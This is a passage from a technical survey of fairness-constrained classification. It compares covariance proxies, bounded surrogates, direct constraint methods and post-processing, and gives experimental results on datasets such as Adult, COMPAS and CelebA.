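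Lohaus and colleagues trained RBF models on 1,000 people from the Adult data, using the linear proxy with many combinations of threshold and regularisation. Regularisation affected the gap in positive decisions more than the threshold did. When regularisation was weak, changing the threshold had no effect on the gap. Lowering the threshold narrowed the gap only when regularisation was strong enough to keep the model simple.

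Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few people. Suppose group 0 has 100 people and its mean score is 0.5 too low. Raising one true positive's score from 3 to 53 closes the difference. This changes no decision, and that person's logistic loss falls slightly, from 0.05 to almost zero.

They then tested both kernels on six datasets, with the threshold set to zero and the sensitive attribute left out of the features. For FNR, they applied the linear constraint to true positives only. The table gives the test-data gaps in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, first without the constraint and then with it.

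| Data | Positive decisions, linear | Positive decisions, RBF | FNR, linear | FNR, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25 → 0 | 21 → 20 | 18 → 9 | 24 → 15 |
| COMPAS | 20 → 3 | 20 → 12 | 24 → 0 | 23 → 21 |
| Dutch census | 17 → 3 | 16 → 13 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Communities and Crime | 65 → 15 | 67 → 45 | 55 → 12 | 65 → 30 |
| CelebA | 25 → 21 | 20 → 17 | 26 → 22 | 16 → 16 |
| German credit | 5 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 3 | 6 → 3 |

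The constraint usually worked much better for linear models, but two of the best results came from models that were no more accurate than a classifier that gives everyone the same label. These were the linear model with no gap in positive decisions on Adult and the model with no gap in FNR on COMPAS.

The RBF models failed for different reasons on the two datasets. On Adult, the difference in mean scores was close to zero on the test data, but the gap in positive decisions was still 20 points, so the problem was the surrogate. On COMPAS, the constraint did not generalize to the test data. The mean scores of true positives had to be equal in training, but they differed by 0.53 on the test data, more than the 0.46 without any constraint. Zafar and colleagues found no such overfitting on COMPAS, but they used a linear model.

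Much of the trouble with RBF models arose because Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation by accuracy alone. When they instead chose the fairest setting with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the constrained RBF models became about as fair as the best methods in the comparison. Using a simple model does not guarantee that the proxy will work, since the linear models still failed on CelebA for both kinds of gap and on Adult for FNR. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling from other yes/no attributes of the photograph. There the constraint cut the difference in mean scores from 0.51 to 0.02 on test data, but the gap in positive decisions fell by only 4 points.

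These experiments did not include the error proxy. Lohaus and colleagues plotted a version of it for positive decisions, using a family of linear classifiers on synthetic data. They found that it was closer to the true gap than the linear proxy was, but still far off for classifiers that do not give everyone the same decision.

The error proxy should be somewhat harder for a flexible model to satisfy by changing distances alone, because it counts only mistakes. Suppose each group has 100 true negatives, with 10 false positives in group 0 and 20 in group 1, all at distance 1. Moving one of group 0's false positives out to distance 11 makes the covariance zero and leaves the 10-point gap in false positive rates, but it raises that person's logistic loss from 1.3 to 11. Moving all of group 1's false positives in to distance 0.5 also makes the covariance zero without correcting any decisions,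 and it lowers their loss.

### A few distant people

Distant points can distort even a linear model. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, giving the example of one woman whose high score balances five low ones. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (2021), show how much one such person can affect training. On their synthetic data, an unconstrained logistic regression was 89% accurate, with a gap of 33 points in positive decisions. Penalising the linear surrogate cut the gap to 3 points but lowered accuracy to 74%. They then added one person with a positive label to the disadvantaged group, with both features equal to 1,000, far beyond everyone else's. With that person included, achieving the same 3-point gap reduced accuracy to 53%.

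The unconstrained classifier did not change, because it already classified the new person correctly. The error proxy would also give that person no weight as long as the decision stayed correct, since distant people affect it only when they are misclassified.

Such people are common in some real datasets. Yao and colleagues used boxplots to count the outliers among logistic regression scores. These made up more than 5% of the test data on Adult and COMPAS but less than 1% on Bank. Almost all had positive predictions, and the negative scores stayed closer to the boundary.

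If the same pattern holds among misclassified people, false positives will include more extreme distances than false negatives, so the false positive covariance will depend more on a few individuals. Of the five COMPAS features Zafar and colleagues used, only the number of prior offences can take extreme values. A defendant with a very long record who did not reoffend within two years could count as much in the covariance as several borderline false positives, although each false positive adds the same amount to the FPR.

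Yao and colleagues also recommend balancing group sizes. In their tests, duplicating records from the smaller group or dropping records from the larger one made positive decisions more equal, though accuracy sometimes fell. Group sizes drop out of the identity when the covariance is exactly zero, so rebalancing alone cannot remove the effect of unequal error distances. It could still help by making both groups count equally in the loss and, if the smaller group gains new people rather than copies, by making that group's averages less noisy.

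### Penalties that can fall without limit

Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance from both sides. Bendekgey and Sudderth instead add a penalty to the loss, which suits neural networks better because ordinary gradient descent can handle it. They minimise

L(theta) + λ × (average surrogate in group a − average surrogate in group b),

where a is the group with the higher rate at the start and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For FPR, the averages cover only the true negatives. The penalty contains no absolute value, so it can become negative. If the surrogate is unbounded, the penalty may fall faster than the loss rises, and training then keeps increasing the weights and largely ignores its predictions. Bendekgey and Sudderth call this degeneracy and derive values of λ above which it must occur.

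On the Adult data, with the linear surrogate, that value was only about 0.066. A single feature, an indicator for jobs in protective services, was responsible. Training could reduce the penalty indefinitely by making this feature's weight more and more negative. The indicator applied to just 4% of people, so the problem barely showed in accuracy, but the predicted probabilities became far worse.

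The error proxy can also degenerate, as it did on COMPAS, but it needs a stronger penalty to do so because every false positive adds to the loss. If a true negative in group b is already far on the wrong side of the boundary, raising that person's score by 1 adds about 1/N to the average loss and reduces the penalty by λ divided by the number of true negatives in group b. This lowers the total objective only if λ exceeds the share of the whole dataset made up of group b's true negatives. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that the error proxy cannot degenerate when λ is below this share and the features are non-negative. In the COMPAS data, white defendants who did not reoffend make up 24% of the total, so the limit would be 0.24. The linear surrogate can degenerate at any positive λ.

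The original method prevents this runaway because it limits the covariance on both sides, so a value far below −c violates the constraint. The theorem therefore applies when designers turn the proxy into a one-sided penalty, as they might for a deep network.

Deep networks also learn their own features, so training can produce one on which the groups differ enough to make degeneracy easy. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained an image network from random initial weights on the CelebA photographs. With the linear surrogate for positive decisions, the network degenerated almost immediately, and its average log-likelihood was a thousand times worse than with competing surrogates. The problem was less severe on a smaller set of faces and on Yelp reviews, where the networks had been pre-trained on other data. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that pre-training protects the model but did not test this separately.

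### Upper and lower bounds

In 2019, Wu and colleagues tried to guarantee fairness by enclosing the true gap between two surrogates. As Lohaus and colleagues describe the method, it first rewrites the gap in positive decisions as

(share of group 1 with a positive decision) + (share of group 0 with a negative decision) − 1.

Replacing the two shares with the averages of max(0, 1 + d) and max(0, 1 − d) gives an upper bound on the gap. Replacing them with the averages of min(1, d) and min(1, −d) gives a lower bound. The upper bound is convex and the lower bound is concave, so the problem stays convex when the constraints set a maximum for the upper bound and a minimum for the lower bound.

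These two limits can easily contradict each other. Let M be the mean score of group 1 minus that of group 0. Since max(0, 1 + d) is never less than 1 + d, the upper bound is at least 1 + M. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is at most M − 1. The upper bound can therefore be below 1 only if M is negative, and the lower bound can be above −1 only if M is positive. No classifier can meet both conditions, so requiring both bounds to lie within 5 points of zero would leave no solution.

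Wu and colleagues derive looser limits on the bounds that still guarantee the true gap stays within a chosen level. Lohaus and colleagues tested these limits on a small synthetic dataset and found no solution when the designer required a gap of 1.13 or less in both directions. The gap between two rates can never exceed 1, so the only requirements that could be met were ones that every classifier already satisfied.

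Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid the contradiction by keeping only the upper bound, for the group that initially had the higher rate. If this bound is small, that group's rate cannot be much higher than the other's, but it can still be much lower. By the argument above, a hinge-based upper bound near zero also requires the favoured group to have the lower mean score. They therefore raise λ gradually and stop when the actual gap, counted from the decisions, is within the tolerance.

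### Surrogates closer to the step

The surrogates differ in their treatment of people near the boundary and people far from it. Here are their values at three scores, and their slopes at a score of 4:

| Surrogate | Formula | At −2 | At 0.5 | At 4 | Slope at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if d ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear proxy | d | −2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Error proxy, true negatives | max(0, d) | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
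| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^d) | 0.13 | 0.97 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−d)) | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| General sigmoid, w = 8 | 1/(1 + e^(−8d)) | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | Almost 0 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, c = 3 | tanh(3·max(0, d)) | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Almost 0 |

Yao and colleagues propose the general sigmoid, whose parameter w controls how sharply it rises. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* proposes the hyperbolic tangent, whose parameter c has the same role. Both functions give a person with a score of 4 nearly the same value as a person with a score of 10, so people far from the decision boundary can no longer dominate the constraint.

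Sharper surrogates give the optimiser a weaker gradient. Under the error proxy, a false positive at a score of 4 affects the slope as much as one at 0.5, but under the sharper surrogates it has almost no effect, and only people close to the boundary affect how the optimiser adjusts the weights. Increasing w or c brings the surrogate closer to the step, but it also brings back the flat slopes that made direct constraints awkward. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* sets c = 3 by experiment. Yao and colleagues choose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on a validation set. That set held only 5% of the data, or about 264 people on COMPAS, where the standard error of a gap in positive decisions is around 6 points, so the choice there must have been close to random.

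The bounded surrogates are also not convex, as the linear proxy is, so training may stop at a local optimum. Unlike the error proxy, they are not already written as a difference of convex functions.

Suppose a general sigmoid surrogate is within γ of the step for everyone, and its group averages differ by at most ε. The true gap in positive decisions is then at most ε + 2γ. The theorem by Yao and colleagues gives a limit of ε/2 + γ, which is wrong because its proof assumes a surrogate that is zero at the boundary, and the sigmoid is one half there. For example, if everyone in group 1 has a surrogate value of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 has 0.1, then γ = 0.1, ε = 0.8 and the true gap is 1. This equals the correct limit and exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.5.

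The corrected bound supports the same advice, to make γ small by using a large w. But γ depends on the person closest to the boundary, and for someone exactly on it, γ is one half whatever the value of w. A second theorem allows some exceptions, but its bound loosens as their number grows. The sigmoid thus removes the problem of distant people but is inaccurate for people near the boundary. The optimiser can also still reduce the measured difference by shrinking the weights, without changing any decision. For example, dividing scores of 2 and −2 by ten changes their sigmoid values from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.55 and 0.45.

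For the original error proxy, Yao and colleagues prove a separate bound. In the notation used here, if every false positive lies at a distance between 1 − γ and 1 + γ, then

|FPR0 − FPR1| ≤ c/(s0·s1) + γ·(FPR0 + FPR1).

This bound is not very informative in practice, because some false positives usually lie very close to the decision boundary. That makes γ nearly 1 and the last term almost FPR0 + FPR1, a sum the gap can never exceed anyway.

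Their other proposal, balanced surrogates, keeps the same surrogate function but rescales its average for one group. The scaling factor is chosen so that the surrogate difference equals the true gap under the current weights. The model is then retrained and the factor updated, repeatedly, until the factor settles. They applied this to positive decisions, but it can also be used for error rates. In the earlier example, group 0 had an FPR of 10% at distance 2, and group 1 had 20% at distance 1, so both products were 0.2 and the covariance was zero. Multiplying group 1's product by 1.5 makes the difference −0.1, which is the true gap. Because the difference is no longer zero, the next round of training could reduce it.

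### Results for positive decisions

Yao and colleagues compared the surrogates with a linear classifier on three datasets. The table gives accuracy and the gap in positive decisions, with the standard deviation of the gap in brackets.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8%; 18.2 (1.8) | 91.0%; 19.2 (0.3) | 66.6%; 28.1 (3.5) |
| Linear | 81.0%; 6.0 (2.0) | 89.2%; 3.7 (4.1) | 63.6%; 3.9 (2.2) |
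| Linear, balanced | 81.5%; 5.3 (1.0) | 89.1%; 3.2 (3.9) | 62.6%; 3.5 (1.3) |
| Sigmoid | 80.2%; 3.3 (1.1) | 88.9%; 2.1 (4.4) | 62.9%; 3.4 (1.3) |
| General sigmoid | 80.5%; 2.9 (1.0) | 88.9%; 1.4 (3.1) | 62.7%; 3.0 (1.8) |

The general sigmoid left a smaller gap than the linear surrogate on all three datasets. Only the improvement on Adult was large compared with the variation between runs, and it came with a half-point drop in accuracy. Most of the benefit came from bounding the surrogate, since the ordinary sigmoid did nearly as well. Balancing slightly narrowed the gap for the linear surrogate but widened it for the general sigmoid on Adult, from 2.9 to 3.7 points.

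Bendekgey and Sudderth found that the bounded sigmoid was slightly less accurate than their other surrogates on larger tasks with deep networks. They attribute this to additional local optima.

### Results for error rates

The hyperbolic tangent paper tested FNR as well as positive decisions, on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and CelebA. Its method lost the least accuracy in nearly all of the eight comparisons, and was usually fairer than methods that were equally accurate. In one case the linear proxy was slightly more accurate but left a much larger gap. However, the paper trained a neural network with a new algorithm for balancing several objectives, and took its baseline results from the kernel models of Lohaus and colleagues. The network, the algorithm or the way of selecting the final model could account for the improvement as easily as the surrogate could.

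Bendekgey and Sudderth provide a cleaner test for FPR, because they change the surrogate within the same training framework. Their most successful alternative to the error proxy was the log-sigmoid difference, which replaces max(0, d) with log(1 + e^d). The two functions are almost the same far from the boundary, but the log-sigmoid has no corner at zero. It also has the same form as the logistic loss of a true negative, so the penalty amounts to giving people different weights in an ordinary logistic regression:

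- true negatives in group a have weight 1 + λ/(their share of the dataset);
- true negatives in group b have weight 1 − λ/(their share of the dataset);
- true positives keep a weight of 1.

On the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.1, a black defendant who did not reoffend would have a weight of 1.35 and a white one a weight of 0.59. As long as no weight is negative, the problem for a linear model is convex, so it needs no convex-concave procedure. The method resembles the simple baseline of Zafar and colleagues, which penalises one group's errors more heavily, but it adjusts the weights of all examples with a negative label instead of only the misclassified ones.

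On Adult and COMPAS, the new surrogates performed about as well as earlier methods, but the differences were clearer for the deep network on CelebA. In their experiments, Bendekgey and Sudderth saw the error proxy degenerate but never saw the log-sigmoid difference do so, though in theory both can. Surrogates with a corner also took about ten times as long to converge. The log-sigmoid is no closer to the step function than the error proxy is, and both grow without limit. The log-sigmoid's advantage on error rates came from its smoothness, which made training faster and more stable.

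## Do direct constraints leave smaller gaps?

A direct constraint limits the error rates themselves, counted from the classifier's decisions. These counts have no useful gradient to train on, so the main direct methods train on an ordinary loss or a surrogate and use the counts to set how heavily to penalise the gap. In tests against covariance constraints, direct methods left far smaller gaps on some datasets but not on others. Nearly all of those tests used the linear proxy, so they are weaker evidence about how direct methods compare with the error proxy.

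### Changing the cost of each mistake

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the problem into a series of ordinary training runs in which some mistakes cost more than others. To equalise FPRs between two groups, they keep the cost of a false negative at 1 and set the cost of a false positive to

1 + λ/q0 in group 0, and 1 − λ/q1 in group 1,

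where q0 and q1 are the shares of the whole dataset made up of each group's true negatives. These are the same weights as in the log-sigmoid penalty of Bendekgey and Sudderth. If λ rises above 0.24 on the COMPAS data, the cost for white defendants becomes negative, and the method then trains on white defendants who did not reoffend as if they had.

The algorithm finds λ as follows:

1. Start with λ at zero.
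2. Train a classifier with the current costs, using any learner that accepts weighted examples.
3. Count that classifier's FPR in each group. If group 0's is too high, raise λ, and if group 1's is too high, lower it.
4. Return to step 2 with the new costs. Stop when neither a different λ nor a different classifier would improve the average result by more than a small amount, ν.

The output is a randomized classifier that, for each new person, draws one of the classifiers from step 2 at random and uses its decision. This avoids the non-convexity described in the first section. Suppose one classifier has an FPR gap of 8 points and another has a gap of −4 points. Averaging their weights could produce a gap of any size, but using the first for a third of decisions and the second for the rest gives an expected gap of zero.

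Agarwal and colleagues apply the tolerance ε to the gap between each group's rate and the rate for everyone, not to the gap between the two groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation software, therefore warns that the gap between two groups can be twice the chosen bound. This worst case requires groups of equal size. In general, the gap is at most ε divided by the larger group's share of the true negatives, or 1.85ε for COMPAS and 1.1ε if that share is 90%.

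Agarwal and colleagues prove that the lottery has nearly the lowest error possible under the constraints. Their worst-case bound on the running time is very loose. For equalized odds with two groups and ν = 0.01, the algorithm could take 3.7 billion rounds to guarantee that the training rates exceed their limits by at most one percentage point. It can stop much earlier, because it checks in each round how close it is to a solution.

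The proof also assumes that step 2 finds the classifier with the lowest weighted count of mistakes. That task is computationally hard in general, so the result does not contradict the hardness proof by Woodworth and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss. Training therefore still uses a surrogate, but a poor surrogate cannot hide a gap, because step 3 measures the gap from real decisions.

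They tested the reduction on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and records of 20,649 law students. They included z among the features and held out a quarter of each dataset. The reduction generally matched or beat the other methods. Post-processing left gaps statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at a similar gap. The experiments did not include a covariance constraint.

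### Real rates for the penalty, a surrogate for the slope

Training a new classifier in every round takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) instead adjusts the weights and the penalties together in a single run, treating training as a game between two players. One player changes the classifier's weights by following a slope, so it uses a surrogate for the constraint. The other sets the size of the penalty, which requires only the constraint's value, so it can use the actual error rates. If the surrogate indicates a violation but the actual error rates do not, the penalty falls.

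This procedure also produces a lottery, which picks at random among snapshots of the classifier saved during training. Cotter and colleagues use a linear program to find the best mix of snapshots, and they prove that it needs at most one more classifier than there are constraints. Limiting a single error-rate gap takes two constraints, an upper and a lower limit, but two classifiers are still enough because the gap cannot be at both limits at once.

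Their experiment on the Adult data isolates the effect of using real rates. They trained linear models and required each of four groups (women, men, black people and white people) to have a true positive rate of at least 95% of the overall rate. One version used a hinge surrogate for both players, and the other used it only to compute the slope. The table gives the test error and the true positive rates, as percentages of the overall rate, for the two groups that fell short without a constraint.

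| Method | Test error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both players | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for the slope, real rates for the penalty | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Training with the surrogate alone overshot the requirement and produced an error rate 1.3 points higher. With real rates, both groups reached exactly 95.0% on the training data and fell just short on the test data, with no loss of accuracy. The result shows that counting real decisions helps, but not how a covariance constraint would have performed, because the surrogate was a hinge and the limit was one-sided.

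*Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) reports a similar result on COMPAS. Choosing at random between just two sets of neural network weights equalized the true positive rates of black and white defendants, but only on the training set.

### Searching for the right penalty

SearchFair, the method that Lohaus and colleagues propose in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, produces a single classifier and needs no lottery. It minimises

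L(theta) + λ·R(theta) + β·(squared size of the weights),

where R is a convex surrogate for the signed gap, so it falls as the disadvantaged group gains. With λ = 0 there is no fairness penalty. With λ = 1 the penalty is usually strong enough to reverse the gap. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero at some value in between. SearchFair looks for that value by halving the interval:

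1. Train at λ = 0 and λ = 1, and check that the two gaps have opposite signs.
2. Train at the midpoint and count the gap.
3. Keep the half of the interval whose ends still have opposite signs, and repeat ten times.
4. Return whichever end of the last interval has the smaller gap.

The surrogate only has to move the classifier in the right direction, because the stopping point depends on the counted gap. In principle, R could be the linear covariance, if a large enough λ reverses the gap. The search takes twelve training runs, each a convex problem. By default, fairensics allows up to 50 convex problems for one threshold of the error proxy, so the covariance method does not necessarily take less computation.

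The theorem guarantees that a fair classifier exists along the path, but not that it is accurate. That classifier may give everyone the same label.

### SearchFair and the two-player method against covariance

In the most useful head-to-head test, Lohaus and colleagues compared the linear covariance constraint, restricted to true positives, with SearchFair and the method of Cotter and colleagues. No classifier used z as a feature, and every method aimed for a gap of zero. The table gives the FNR gap in percentage points and the accuracy, averaged over ten runs on test data.

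| Data | Model | Covariance | SearchFair | Two-player method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Linear | 22; 84% | 1; 83% | 2; 83% |
| CelebA | RBF | 16; 85% | 2; 84% | 3; 84% |
| Adult | Linear | 9; 80% | 0; 76% | 0; 76% |
| Adult | RBF | 15; 81% | 5; 80% | 6; 80% |
| COMPAS | Linear | 0; 54% | 1; 55% | 1; 55% |
| COMPAS | RBF | 21; 67% | 9; 62% | 8; 60% |
| Communities and Crime | Linear | 12; 78% | 14; 78% | 12; 79% |
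| Communities and Crime | RBF | 30; 83% | 30; 81% | 34; 81% |
| Dutch census | Linear | 2; 81% | 1; 81% | 1; 81% |
| Dutch census | RBF | 1; 82% | 1; 82% | 0; 81% |
| German credit | Linear | 3; 74% | 4; 75% | 4; 74% |
| German credit | RBF | 3; 74% | 4; 74% | 3; 75% |

The direct methods had their clearest advantage on CelebA. With a linear model, they almost eliminated a 22-point gap while losing one point of accuracy, and the results hardly varied between runs. The covariance constraint failed there because it ruled out the fair classifiers. In SearchFair's classifier, the mean scores of the two groups' true positives still differed by 0.38, although their FNRs were nearly equal. The covariance constraint reduced that difference to 0.04 but left the FNRs far apart. A covariance target other than zero might have done much better, but Lohaus and colleagues did not try one.

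The direct methods also did better on Adult with the RBF model, where SearchFair cut the gap from 15 points to 5 and lost one point of accuracy. On COMPAS with the RBF model, the gap was 12 points smaller but accuracy fell by 5 points, so part of the improvement may simply come from the lower accuracy. With the linear model on Adult, both direct methods closed the gap by giving almost everyone the same label, which is right 76% of the time. The covariance classifier had 80% accuracy and a 9-point gap, and neither outcome is clearly better.

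On the other three datasets, and on COMPAS with a linear model, the direct methods did not do better. On the Dutch dataset, the unconstrained classifiers already had gaps of only 1 or 2 points. On COMPAS, all three linear classifiers were close to useless. The German test sets had only 300 people, so differences of one point are not meaningful. On Communities and Crime, the gaps varied by 6 to 13 points between runs, and no method was reliably better.

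The comparison is sound in that all the methods lacked z at decision time and the figures come from test data. The tuning is a weaker point, since the covariance method caught up on most datasets once Lohaus and colleagues considered fairness when choosing the regularisation (see the previous section). They object that such tuning makes it unclear whether the constraint or the regularisation made the classifier fair. That matters for understanding the proxy, but a designer who only wants a small gap can use both.

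The direct methods had a larger advantage for rates of positive decisions, but sometimes with an equally large loss of accuracy. On Communities and Crime with a linear model, SearchFair left a gap of 1 point and the covariance constraint left 15. But SearchFair's accuracy was 67%, compared with 73% for the covariance constraint and 66% for giving every community the same label.

### Other comparisons

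In their experiments, Celis and colleagues include the error proxy but constrain different rates with their own method. That method first estimates how likely each label and group is for a person with given features. The best fair classifier then applies a cut-off to the predicted probability plus correction terms, and a convex program finds the size of the corrections. Unlike the covariance method, their method can also limit error rates that divide by the number of predictions, such as the share of positive predictions that are wrong.

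On the Adult data, Celis and colleagues limited that share directly. The lower group's share was 0.85 of the higher group's (standard deviation 0.03), at 83% accuracy. With the covariance constraint on false positives, the ratio was 0.80 (standard deviation 0.08), at 85% accuracy. The ratio was already 0.84 without any constraint, so the direct method hardly improved it. For rates of positive decisions, the direct method reached a ratio of 0.89 at 77% accuracy, compared with 0.83 at 79% for the linear proxy. When they constrained both rates at once, accuracy fell to 44%.

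A direct constraint on rates calculated from a wrong model can leave a gap in the real decisions, just as a surrogate can. On COMPAS, the best ratio for wrong positive predictions that Celis and colleagues report for their direct method was about 0.80, while post-processing reached 0.98. They attribute the lower ratio to the Gaussian model they used to estimate the probabilities, which fits COMPAS badly.

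Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, compared a covariance constraint with a method that learns its penalties during training. They measured the gap in positive decisions with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives accuracy, followed by the gap in points.

| Data (sensitive attribute) | No constraint | Learned penalties | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
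| Adult (race) | 84.2%; 18.5 | 83.4%; 5.5 | 73.3%; 10.4 |
| Credit default (gender) | 81.6%; 1.6 | 81.7%; 1.0 | 63.0%; 1.1 |
| Bank (age) | 82.6%; 44.7 | 81.4%; 12.2 | 78.6%; 3.6 |

The covariance method left the smaller gap on Bank, by more than 8 points, but its accuracy was about 3 points lower. Its accuracy on Adult is suspicious because it is below the 76% you would get by predicting that nobody earns over $50,000. Zafar and colleagues reached 83.9% on Adult with a gap of 9 points, though for gender rather than race. Fioretto and colleagues say their baseline limits the covariance of the group with the loss, not with the score. They also trained it as a neural network with settings chosen for a different model.

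The winning method also uses a proxy. Counts of real decisions are not differentiable, so Fioretto and colleagues instead matched the average outputs of two networks, one trained on each group. This is close to the linear proxy's condition on mean scores, so the comparison cannot show that counting real decisions helps.

In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, a 2025 Lehigh University report, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis argue against covariance constraints because scores have no upper limit, so a small covariance guarantees nothing about the rates. They instead place a firm limit on a steep, bounded surrogate, rather than adding a penalty. According to their theorem, the true gap in positive decisions is at most ε + γ if the surrogate gap is at most ε and every surrogate value is within γ of the actual decision, coded 0 or 1. The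 previous section's example, with values of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, violates this bound too. The correct bound is (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which for ε = γ = 0.05 is 10.5 percentage points instead of 10.

Their experiments constrained the ratio of positive decisions on Adult and a law school dataset. An ordinary sigmoid missed the required ratio by a wide margin, but one 50 times steeper matched it closely. They present these results on training data and report similar ones on test data.

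The covariance constraint could reach a range of ratios in the same experiments, and all three constraints kept accuracy high. Khatti and colleagues object that a designer cannot tell in advance which covariance limit will give the required ratio. That supports the earlier conclusion about the threshold c, but it is not evidence that the covariance method leaves a larger gap after tuning. The experiments also leave out error rates.

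After covariance training, a designer can also add a direct step that chooses a cut-off by its accuracy and unfairness. The Julia package *FairML* (Burgard and Pamplona, 2024) tries 99 cut-offs on the predicted probability and chooses the one with the highest accuracy minus unfairness on the training data, excluding any that lower accuracy by more than 5%. The same cut-off applies to every group. Moving it is equivalent to changing the model's intercept, which does not affect the linear proxy.

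In Burgard and Pamplona's 100 simulations, the cut-off alone helped slightly, and combining it with a covariance constraint worked better than either alone. This held for disparate impact and for the average of the FPR and FNR gaps. They used only synthetic data and did not compare the combination with a direct constraint.

### Overfitting to small groups

A direct constraint can close the gap on the training data and still leave a large one on new data. On Communities and Crime, both direct methods were trained on 1,500 examples with a target FNR gap of zero, but their RBF models had gaps of 30 and 34 points on the test data. Agarwal and colleagues show that the sampling error in a group's FPR shrinks only with the square root of the number of negative examples in that group. A large dataset therefore helps little if one group has few negative examples.

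Even with a simple model, if the training gap exactly equals the limit, sampling error alone puts the true gap above the limit about half the time. Half of the COMPAS data contains about 757 black and 640 white defendants who did not reoffend, so with FPRs near 25% the gap has a standard error of 2.3 points. To be 95% confident that the true gap is below 5 points, a designer would need a training gap of about 1.2 points. Training chooses the weights that perform best on the sample, so the margin should be larger than this 3.8 points.

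One proposed remedy is to fit the weights on one part of the data and set the penalties on another. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* tests this on Adult, with limits of 1 to 5 points on the gap in positive decisions. With the split, the constraint held only slightly more often on new data, and accuracy varied more because fewer examples were left to fit the weights. With the paper's own method, the constraint held as often as the user specified.

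Covariance constraints are also subject to sampling error, since they too depend on averages within small groups. One advantage of direct constraints is that a designer can calculate the necessary margin in percentage points before training.

### Lotteries and exact solutions

The methods of Agarwal and colleagues and Cotter and colleagues may treat two identical people differently because they can choose at random among several classifiers. The random choice matters only for people on whom the classifiers disagree, but the unequal treatment is a serious objection when a defendant's detention depends on that choice. Post-processing for equalized odds can also involve random decisions, and in the version that *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) describes, a linear program sets their probabilities.

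A designer can avoid the lottery by averaging the classifiers or taking a vote among them, as Cotter and colleagues suggest, but this loses the guarantee on the error rates. Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search, which trains one classifier at each of many penalty settings and lets the designer pick one. It sometimes failed to reach the lowest gaps on the training data but did nearly as well as the lottery on test data. For equalized odds, the search has two dimensions with two groups and six with four, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

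Mixed-integer programming can constrain error rates directly, without a surrogate or a lottery. The designer gives each person in the training set a variable v that must be 0 or 1, and adds linear conditions that force v to be 1 when theta·x is positive and 0 when it is negative. A group's FPR is then the average of v over its members whose true label is negative, so the limit |FPR0 − FPR1| ≤ ε becomes a pair of linear inequalities. The solver divides the possible values of v into branches and discards any branch that cannot contain the best answer. If it finishes, it has proved that no linear classifier within the limit does better on the training data. *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos, 2019) applies mixed-integer programming to decision trees to limit disparate treatment and disparate impact.

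The drawback is that solving time can grow exponentially with the number of people. People with identical features must receive the same decision and can share a variable, so COMPAS, with five mostly categorical features, is more realistic to solve exactly than CelebA. An exact solution for COMPAS would show how much of the residual gap comes from the covariance proxy and how much from its solver stopping at a local optimum. Sampling error would remain, because error rates that match exactly on the training data can still differ on new people.

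### Is constrained training necessary?

Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that post-processing is better than its reputation. They say researchers often mistakenly compare fairness methods that start from different underlying models, or classifiers that satisfy the fairness condition to different degrees. To correct for both errors, Cruz and Hardt take a classifier trained under a constraint and choose the group cut-offs that maximise its accuracy with no fairness requirement. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how good the underlying model is.

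They evaluated thousands of models on several tabular datasets. At every level of fairness, post-processing an accurate unconstrained model did at least as well as any other method they could test. Both errors also affect the comparisons above. For example, the unconstrained model of Celis and colleagues was 83% accurate on Adult, while the two classifiers with error covariance constraints were 85% accurate, so the difference may be unrelated to the constraints.

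This seems to conflict with Woodworth and colleagues' example, in which post-processing was right half the time and a fair classifier 80%. But the example depends on an original classifier that ignores a useful feature. Logistic regression would use both group membership and the feature if their errors as predictors are independent. Its scores would be about 3.6 or 0.8 in one group and −0.8 or −3.6 in the other, depending on the feature. Cut-offs of 2.2 in the first group and −2.2 in the second would recover the 80% classifier. The example is therefore a good reason to keep detailed scores, but a weaker reason to build fairness into training.

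Cruz and Hardt's result helps only a decision-maker who may use group membership. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. As of 2026, other fields have their own rules, but a public body's race-specific cut-offs would have to pass strict scrutiny, the test under which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

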